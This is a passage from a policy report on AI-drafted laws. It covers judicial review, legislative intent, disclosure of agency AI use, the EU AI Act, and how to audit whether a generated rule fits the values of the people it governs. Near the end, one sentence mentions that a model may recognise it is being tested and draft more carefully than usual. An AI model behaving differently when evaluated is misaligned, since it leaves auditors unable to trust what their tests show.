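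The case fits what Jones and Ünel predict. Cooper found HHS's evidence and reasons inadequate and did not need to establish how the department had produced them. The false citations still hurt the department because they left its argument for body literacy with almost no support.

### Why courts ask less about statutes

If Congress put Draft B's 12-mile limit into a statute, no court would ask where the number came from. American courts uphold most economic and safety laws if they can think of any legitimate reason for them, even one that no legislator had in mind. Since 1892 federal courts have also treated the signed text of a law as conclusive proof that Congress passed it. British courts likewise refuse to examine how Parliament passed an Act.

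The usual justification for reviewing statutes less closely than regulations is that legislators answer to voters, and a judge who could inspect how they work might find an excuse to strike down laws the judge disliked. Agency officials are mostly unelected and use powers delegated by the legislature, so courts expect them to give reasons. The same AI-drafted text would therefore face more scrutiny as a regulation than as a statute, even though a statute is often harder to repeal.

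Some courts expect legislatures to show how they arrived at a rule. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the country's basic welfare rates, partly because legislators had not calculated them in a transparent and sound way. A legislature that took such rates from a chatbot and could not explain the calculation would have trouble meeting that standard.

In the United States, a law that treats everyone alike on paper but harms one racial group more is usually unconstitutional only if lawmakers intended the harm. AI drafting could make that intent difficult to prove. Suppose a model drafts a rule limiting robot deliveries to districts with few reported thefts, and this excludes mostly Black neighbourhoods. The legislators may never have discussed the condition, and the model has no intention that a court would recognise. Residents would lose a service even though nobody had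 made a decision they could challenge.

### What the legislature meant

Courts also have to interpret statutes, and judges often ask what the legislature intended. Rabanos and Spaić found that the Porto Alegre councillor intended to make a law but had no intention behind its particular words. This is less unusual than it sounds, because few members of any legislature read every clause they vote on, and NPR notes that legislators often leave the drafting to their staff. When hundreds of members vote for a bill for different reasons, they do not share one intention about a given clause.

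Many American judges therefore look for the meaning that a reasonable reader would give the words, an approach called textualism. It seems well suited to AI-drafted laws, since it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. But textualists usually assume that a legislature chose its words with care. If one clause of a robot law makes "the operator" pay for injuries and the next makes "the company" buy insurance, a court may conclude that these are different parties. A model might have switched terms only because the second clause sounded better that way. Judges know that hurried human drafters do this too, but they apply the assumption anyway.

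Other judges give more weight to a law's purpose, which they look for in committee reports and sponsors' speeches. These sources are less useful if a model writes them as well, because it can produce plausible reasons without any information about what the politicians wanted, as with the Romanian bills. A judge who relied on them could follow a purpose that no legislator had.

Rosário's 49-word prompt is some evidence of what he intended, since he wrote it himself before the text existed, but the other councillors voted on the bill without having seen it. A court that followed the prompt would give one member's private instruction more weight than the text the whole council had approved. The prompt could reasonably help to explain an obvious slip, such as a reference to the wrong section, but it would be a poor reason to override clear words that the public has relied on.

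### California's proposed ban

Maggy Krell, a Democrat, is planning an amendment to the California constitution that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. Krell, who told NPR that "AI is not the 4th branch of government," wants courts to examine how a law was made. The amendment is due to be introduced on 7 December 2026.

The amendment needs the support of two thirds of each house (54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators) and then a majority of voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because it puts the question to the public, and hopes it will start a wider conversation about AI.

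Ryan Calo objects that such a ban needs to specify precisely what it forbids and to whom. His objection is especially serious because the penalty is so severe. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill on delivery robots, changes the speed limit, leaves the other 40 clauses alone and votes for the bill. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether AI had replaced a human decision.

A robot company that disliked the law could sue on this ground and demand the legislator's chat history. Legislators would probably resist, since their internal work often has legal protection from lawsuits. Even a weak case could leave the law's validity uncertain for years. Legislators who used AI would also have a strong reason to hide it, and the public would then know less than it does now.

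Cary Coglianese, who shares some of Krell's concern, doubts that AI can account for all the social and political complexities behind a law. He recalled that when South Korea's president cited Gemini, people objected that they had "elected a president, not an algorithm", and he thinks Americans might feel the same. He also described an "ick factor" about laws from a non-human source, but disgust is not a good reason to invalidate a law that works.

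As a milder way to protect human decisions, the legislature could require sponsors to disclose before a vote which parts of a bill came from AI and who checked them. The other members could discipline a sponsor who lied, but the law would remain valid.

### Finding out whether an agency used AI

People can hold an agency to account for its use of AI only if they know about it. In late 2025, lawyers who deal with environmental agencies complained that it was hard to learn why, how and when the agencies used AI (Rodriguez, 2025, *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*).

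A December 2022 law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their current and planned uses of AI. Readers can learn from these that a department has a tool that sorts comments, but not which regulations the tool affected or what the staff did with its results.

The White House budget office set the current policy in April 2025 in memo M-25-21, in which it urges agencies to adopt AI quickly. The memo also requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers and lets agency heads delegate accountability for accepting AI's risks to other officials. That could help by giving the public a particular person to question. The memo requires extra testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that drafts pipeline rules seems like a clear example, though an agency could argue that it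 based the decision on its staff's review and not on the draft.

Members of the public can use the comment period to ask whether an agency used AI on a proposed rule. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, describes how Governing for Impact did this in 2025 for a rule on the status of some civil servants, proposed by the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. The group asked whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the AI had produced, and how staff had checked and used the results. Ascher concedes that the law may not require an agency to disclose every use of AI. But asking takes little effort, and it is worthwhile because an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure.

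On 1 October 2025, the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four federal bodies for failing to answer its requests for records about SweetREX and other uses of AI to cut regulations. The next day, Student Defense, a student advocacy group, sued the Education Department over AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer public comments. Skerry reports that the Democracy Forward case was still unresolved in May 2026, seven months later. Comment periods often last only one or two months, so records obtained this way may arrive after the rule is final. Agencies may also claim that prompts are part of their internal deliberations, which public records law often lets them withhold.

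Public Citizen, the group Skerry works for, would prefer that agencies not use AI in rulemaking at all. Skerry argues that agencies already know which rules they need, and that corporate and political opposition holds them up.

Because agencies are using AI anyway, Public Citizen also proposes safeguards:

- Agencies would disclose when, how and which AI they used, and label any document that AI helped to produce.
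- They would test each system before use and keep monitoring it.
- People would verify the output, and no decision would be fully automated.
- Federal workers and their unions would have a say in how agencies adopt AI.
- Anyone harmed by an AI-assisted decision could file a complaint.
- Agencies would publish reports comparing AI systems with human alternatives.

The labels may be the least useful of these. If staff use AI to fix commas, nearly every document will soon carry a label, and readers will learn to ignore it. They would learn more from a short list of the choices the model made and a person accepted, such as "the tool suggested the limit of 12 miles per hour, and two engineers checked it against injury data". The comparison with human work could be valuable because it would show whether AI had made an agency's rules better or worse. If the results favoured AI, Public Citizen might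 have to reconsider its opposition.

Crews would rather let agencies develop their own standards. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has long recommended that comment periods last at least 30 days. Most agencies came to follow this recommendation, and courts now use it as a benchmark. Customs on disclosing AI could develop the same way, and they would be harder to attack as judges' inventions. But an agency that does not want to disclose its use of AI has little reason to start such a custom, and many rules could take effect before one exists.

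Jones and Ünel suggest that agencies let the public comment on the choice of model and on how staff reviewed its output. Such comments would catch some problems while the agency could still fix them. They would also give opponents of a rule more to argue about, so an agency might reasonably invite them only on rules in which AI did more than edit.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but its list of these uses does not include drafting laws. The category called "administration of justice and democratic processes" covers only systems that help judges or arbitrators research and apply the law, and systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. A ministry that uses AI to write a law on delivery robots is therefore not using a high-risk system, though a court that uses AI to interpret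 that law may be.

The omission is understandable because the list concentrates on systems that affect identifiable people, such as job applicants and defendants, and a draft law affects nobody until a legislature passes it. But a mistake in a law can affect a whole country, many more people than a mistake in one company's hiring tool. The European Commission can add new uses within the existing categories if they pose a similar risk, so it could try to fit law drafting under "democratic processes".

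Other parts of the Act apply in limited ways. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, whatever their customers use the models for. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. A ministry's explanation of a new bill might count as such a text. But this duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a ministry that checks its drafts, even quickly, may not have to mention the AI.

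## How could one test whether a generated rule fits the values of the people it governs?

A regulation can survive every court challenge and still have effects that the people it governs would reject. Finding this out before the rule takes effect requires checking its value fit, which is how closely its effects in actual cases match a named standard or what those people would endorse. The same check works on human drafts, and an AI draft's score means little unless it is compared with a human draft's score.

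### Choosing the standard

Suppose a model drafts this clause for a town:

> A delivery robot may wait on any pavement for up to ten minutes while a customer collects an order.

An auditor could judge the clause by at least four standards. The findings in this table are invented.

| Standard | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The enabling statute, which gives the town its power to make the rule | The statute tells the town to prevent injuries and allow deliveries. A parked robot rarely injures anyone. | Pass |
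| Constitutional and other basic rights | Disabled people have a right to equal access. They can get past a robot on a wide pavement but not on a narrow one. | Unclear |
| Majority opinion | In a poll, 70% of residents support the clause. | Pass |
| The considered views of those most affected | Wheelchair users hear the companies' case, discuss it and still oppose the clause, because a waiting robot can force them into the road. | Fail |

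A total ban on waiting would satisfy the wheelchair users but fail the statute, because a robot can't deliver anything without stopping.

No test can decide which standard should count, because that is a political question. For a regulation, the statute and basic rights are legal minimums, so a draft that fails either should be rejected. Beyond that, it seems best to report majority opinion and the views of the most affected people separately, because an average would mostly reflect the majority. The town should also choose its standards before anyone sees the draft, so that officials can't pick whichever one it happens to pass.

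*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over how the US allocated donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether these reasonable-sounding criteria were unfair to older patients and some demographic groups, and whether they overlooked urgent cases. A 20-year process that included public consultations led to a new formula, which weighed ten factors and was widely praised by doctors and patient groups.

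### The steps of an audit

Once the town has chosen its standards, it could audit the draft in seven steps. Some are routine for human-drafted rules, while others are still experiments or proposals.

| Step | Use so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the prompts, model versions and edits | Proposed for rulemaking |
| 2. Generate rival drafts and compare their choices | Proposed for rulemaking; researchers have run a similar test on an AI company's rulebook |
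| 3. Apply the draft to cases that a human panel has judged | Researchers have run a similar test on university policies they wrote themselves |
| 4. Have testers search for loopholes | Researchers have tried it on altered copies of real statutes |
| 5. Write the rule as code to check its consistency | In use for some French taxes and benefits |
| 6. Estimate the effects on each group | Governments already do this for many rules |
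| 7. Monitor the rule after adoption and give it an expiry date | Many laws already have expiry dates |

No government seems to have publicly put an AI-drafted rule through all seven.

### Records and rival drafts

The record should include every prompt, the exact model version, the documents the model read and all later edits. Fourie and colleagues add that a named person should answer for each decision a model contributed to. An auditor could then find out whether an official asked for the ten-minute limit, an engineer added it in an edit, or no identifiable person chose it.

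The auditor next gives the same instruction to several models, several times, with differently worded prompts. As Ascher points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, variation between answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide. If nine of twelve drafts let robots wait, for two to fifteen minutes, and three forbid it, the town knows that it has to make a decision about waiting.

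Ascher also thinks that agreement between answers should give users more confidence, which is true for facts but less so for values, because different models often share the same leanings. Even if all twelve drafts make an injured person prove carelessness, the town still has to decide whether it wants that rule. The town could expose such choices by having someone likely to disagree, such as a member of a disability group, write one of the rival drafts.

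Differences in how models apply the same rules can also reveal problems in the rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the rulebook that OpenAI publishes for its models. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and being honest about a business plan. Three models, one of which was also being tested, then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the rulebook. All five answers failed the check for 0.7% of the requests on which the five models disagreed least, and for 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or had several reasonable meanings.

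### A bank of cases

The most direct test of value fit is to apply the draft to particular situations, such as this one: "A robot is waiting outside a bakery on a narrow pavement. A man in a wheelchair can't get past, and the nearest ramp to the road is 50 metres back." Panel members say what should happen without seeing the draft. Other people then work out what the draft would allow, and the auditor counts how often the two answers match.

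In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), Dong, Thorburn and colleagues wrote 20 alternative university policies on speech about harm or violence, ranging from platitudes to precise legal tests, and summarised 20 real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 American adults, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged whether it permitted or prohibited what had happened in each case.

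Dong and colleagues wanted to measure ambiguity, so they asked what each policy meant, not whether it was good. A case's ambiguity score is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of "permitted" verdicts in that case. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel is evenly split. If 27 of 30 people say the policy permits the speech, the score is 0.36. The policy's overall score is the average across all cases.

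To test whether a rule fits people's values, auditors should ask them both what the rule means and what they think should happen. For example, if people disagree about whether a rule lets a robot stay outside a bakery, the drafter needs to reword the rule. If they agree that the rule allows it but think it shouldn't, the town needs a different policy.

Avoiding the conflict with vague wording, such as letting robots wait "where appropriate", may not win a rule broader support. Dong and colleagues found no evidence that it does in four online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In a separate set of British discussions, people were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Simulated raters produced these ambiguity scores, and the statements were not formal rules, so the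 finding is only suggestive.

A language model can help write the cases. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of policies and asked for situations that complied with one policy and broke the other. For the robot drafts at the start of this report, one such case might involve a 300-pound robot, which Draft B allows but is too heavy for Draft A's definition. Such cases quickly show which differences between two drafts matter, but they are harder than most situations on a real pavement. The bank therefore also needs ordinary cases, perhaps drawn at random from complaints and street recordings, and the auditor should score the two kinds separately.

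### What an average of 85% hides

Suppose the bank has 200 ordinary cases, and the draft agrees with the panel on 170 of them, or 85%. If the cases are a random sample of the situations the rule will govern, the 95% interval, which allows for luck in the choice of cases, is

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.85 ± 0.05,

or about 80% to 90%. The auditor then separates the cases by the kind of pedestrian they affect.

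| Cases that affect | Agreement with the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other pedestrians | 144 of 160 (90%) | About 85% to 95% |
| Disabled pedestrians | 26 of 40 (65%) | About 50% to 80% |
| Everyone | 170 of 200 (85%) | About 80% to 90% |

The draft conflicts with the panel's judgments in 10% of the cases about other pedestrians and 35% of those about disabled people. The average agreement rate obscures this difference because four fifths of the cases concern the larger group. If each group had 100 cases, the same rates would give an average agreement of 77.5%. If only ten of the 200 cases concerned disabled people, it would be almost 89%. An official could therefore raise the score by changing the mix of cases, without changing the rule.

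The difference between the groups is 25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 40. It is therefore unlikely to be just luck, but 40 cases are too few to show how serious the problem is. At 80% agreement the town might need to fix a clause or two, whereas at 50% the draft would do no better than a coin toss on yes-or-no cases. To estimate a rate near 65% to within 5 points, the auditor would need

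1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 350

cases about disabled pedestrians, or 310 more. About 90 cases in total would be enough for an estimate to within 10 points. They also have to be different situations, because 350 versions of the bakery case would reveal little more than one.

The town can review the 14 cases of disagreement without waiting for a larger sample. Perhaps ten of them involve a waiting robot, and a duty to leave enough room for a wheelchair would resolve all ten, raising agreement to 36 of 40. The auditor should check the new clause on fresh cases, because a drafter who keeps revising against the same 40 may improve the score without improving the rule.

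The intervals above don't account for uncertainty in the panel's own verdicts. A 16–14 vote is a weak reason to call a draft wrong. The auditor can find out how much this matters by asking a second panel to judge the same cases. If the two panels agree on only 88% of them, a draft that agrees with the first panel on 85% matches it almost as well as another group of people would. The auditor should also test a human-written draft on the same cases. If it scored 80% overall and 55% for disabled pedestrians, the AI's draft would be the better starting point despite its faults.

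### Searching for loopholes

A panel can judge only the cases it sees, so the town also needs people or models to look for ways to obey the clause while defeating its purpose. For instance, a company could program its robots to roll forward ten centimetres every nine minutes and claim that each move restarts the ten-minute limit.

If the testers report no loopholes, the town needs some idea of how good they are at finding them. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a test in which lawyers altered real statutes so that they looked sensible but no longer worked, and AI models looked for the flaws. The lawyers spent three to ten hours on each alteration. In one, slightly narrower definitions legalised conduct that the law was supposed to prohibit. The best of six models from spring 2025 found the planted flaw only 10% of the time. Today's models may do much better, but if a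 department's tester finds only three of ten planted flaws, its failure to find any in the draft is weak evidence that the draft has none.

Human drafters also leave loopholes and traps. Sadler and Sherburn cite the Australian constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several members were dual citizens under foreign laws, some without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

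A rule's wording alone can give some warning of disputes. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal studied 10,000 contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A language model graded each contract's rules for ten kinds of flaw, such as failing to name the source that settles the bet. Given one contract that ended in a dispute and one that didn't, software using these grades could pick out the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts with the worst overall grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

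This is unusually good evidence because the rules were real and people had money at stake. But some events may be both hard to describe and hard to judge, in which case better wording would prevent fewer disputes than one would expect from these numbers. The model's training data may also have included information about some of the disputes, as Hall and Paschal acknowledge.

### Writing the rule as code

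Turning a rule into a computer program makes some contradictions easier to find. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a simple income tax. Households normally pay 20%, those earning $10,000 or less pay 10%, and those with three or more children pay 15%. A family that earns $9,000 and has three children qualifies for both exceptions, so it could owe $900 or $1,350. Each provision is clear on its own, and a reader could easily miss the conflict.

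Catala, a programming language for laws, lets people write a general rule with its exceptions, and a program stops with an error if two exceptions apply at once. The tool CUTECat searches for inputs that cause such errors. It follows one path through the program, finds inputs that would lead to a different path, and repeats this until it has covered every path or runs out of time. For the French housing benefit, it generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time. French officials and others who run such systems already write test cases by hand, which is slow and can miss unusual combinations.

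Another way to test a program is to compare it with a second program for the same law. *Catala* (2021), which introduced the programming language of that name, describes a program of about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, for calculating French family benefits. The program's results matched the official online calculator's on the cases tested, but a close comparison with the version in OpenFisca, an open-source system for tax and benefit rules, revealed a discrepancy. The French tax authority has worked with researchers to move its tax calculations from a programming language designed in 1990 to a more modern system, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022).

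Turning a law into code involves interpreting it. If the law is unclear about which tax rate applies to a family with three children, for example, the programmer still has to code one, and should ask the drafters which they meant instead of choosing. Language models could speed up the translation, but they were not yet reliable at it when *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) tested them. The paper's prototype, which simulates tax planning to expose loopholes, worked on a difficult example. Its developers hope the public will one day be able to test every new law this way.

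Writing rules as code works well for thresholds and payments but poorly for a phrase such as "reasonable care". It also can't show that a rule is fair. A program would correctly apply the rule "Nobody in a wheelchair may claim compensation", which is consistent but unfair.

### Effects on each group, before and after adoption

The case bank counts a minor annoyance and a serious injury as one disagreement each, so the town also has to estimate how much harm or inconvenience the rule would cause different people. Suppose 10,000 people use a street each day, and waiting robots delay 9,900 of them by two seconds and 100 wheelchair users by four minutes. The average delay is only about four seconds, but the wheelchair users, who are 1% of the people, bear more than half of the total delay.

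Such estimates are often wrong, so the town should collect the same figures after the rule takes effect. It could ask wheelchair users to log blocked journeys, and add any unforeseen cases to the bank. It should decide in advance what result would lead it to change the rule, because officials who have already defended a rule may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

If a rule expires after, say, two years, someone has to argue for keeping it. This is useful when a model can produce rules faster than a council can review them. But reviewing expiring rules also takes work, and a council with 50 of them on its agenda might renew them all in one vote. The council might therefore set short expiry dates only for rules with uncertain effects.

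### Helping people form a considered view

A case bank records people's judgements but doesn't let them learn from one another, which is part of what makes a view "considered". The best-known attempt to help people do so with AI is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

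Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model used the opinions to write many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The software used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these and criticised the top one, and the software wrote new versions for a final vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

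In 75 of the groups, one extra person acted as mediator, and was trained and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so this result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced one.

The process also changed some people's minds. The gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, which means that groups moved towards agreement. A comparison group whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. The machine gave weight to minority opinions rather than simply siding with the majority. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 after the criticism.

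Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit stayed the same. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief about robot injuries could end up with a statement that repeats it.

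To use this in an audit, a town could bring wheelchair users, shopkeepers and other residents together and test the draft against what they agree on. But they may agree on something like "robots should wait considerately", which is too vague to decide the case outside the bakery. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that larger groups could produce short, bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and combining their statements in stages, so that people can inspect each stage. It also notes that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training data, which is a concern for any rule about pavements.

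*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation, in which people need not reach agreement. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's goal, training data and way of combining opinions already contain a view of what deliberation is for. For example, a designer can give everyone equal weight or choose the statement that the unhappiest member dislikes least. An audit would be safer if it recorded the remaining disagreement next to any group statement.

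### Asking the public to write principles

The method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is to ask the public for principles instead of opinions on one question. The researchers used it to create a "constitution", a list of principles for training an AI model. A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online discussion platform. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable ones.

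The researchers wanted principles that more than one group supported. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose 95% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, and the first group contains 80% of the voters. Overall support is 82%, but the score is only 0.29. A statement with 80% support in both groups has slightly less support overall but scores 0.64. Dong and colleagues use a simpler measure for similar purposes, the agreement rate in the group that agrees least. By that measure, the robot draft would score 65%.

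About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and performed about as well in language and maths. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the principles, which is the last step of an audit.

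They acknowledge making many decisions themselves, including excluding people who had never heard of generative AI, merging similar statements, and keeping 95 ideas because the company's own constitution had that many. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula reduces this problem only for groups that the software detects. Wheelchair users, for example, may vote like everyone else on most statements, so the software would probably not detect them as a group.

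Principles are also much less specific than rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the public's principles would be too vague as statutes, and that some of the proposals contradicted each other. A town that collected principles for robots might learn only that people want them to be safe, convenient and considerate. It would still need a case bank to find out what people would give up for each. Polis can still help at an earlier stage. Taiwan used it to collect views on how to regulate ride-hailing apps, and the process contributed to later legislation.

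### Can AI judges replace the panel?

Letting language models judge the cases would be faster, and much of the research is moving in that direction. *Habermolt* (2026), for instance, proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because people have limited time to read and write.

The results so far are not good enough for an audit. Dong and colleagues had a model play 30 imaginary people with different backgrounds and judge the university policies. Its ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the human panel's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity worked much worse. For policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings produced nearly the reverse of the intended order.

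AI judges also disagree with one another. In Zhang and colleagues' test, any two of the three models that checked answers against OpenAI's rulebook agreed only about 70% of the time. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

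Agreement between models would not prove that a rule fits people's values either. All five models in He and colleagues' study tended to read principles broadly, so a majority vote among them would keep that bias. If the model that wrote the waiting clause failed to account for a pavement without a ramp, a similar model may miss the same problem when it judges the clause. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and draft more carefully than usual, so auditors should test the draft that officials intend to adopt.

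AI judges are more useful for finding unclear wording. In one study, He and colleagues had one model interpret a rule in 12 ways that lawyers might, such as narrowly or according to its purpose, and then reworded the rule until the model's answers were more consistent. A drafter could do this overnight before showing the text to anyone. People would still have to say whether they want what the clearer rule requires. Dong and colleagues warn that simulated raters could give a process a "veneer of stakeholder consultation" when nobody has consulted the stakeholders.

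Asking people to judge how a rule applies to specific cases is inexpensive. Dong and colleagues paid each participant $6 to judge 40 combinations of a policy and a case, which typically took 18 minutes. At that rate, having 30 people judge each of the 200 robot cases would cost $900, and adding the 310 cases about disabled pedestrians would bring the total to about $2,300. Recruiting local wheelchair users would cost more than recruiting online volunteers, and someone would have to write the cases, but most towns that can afford to regulate delivery robots could still afford to consult the people affected.
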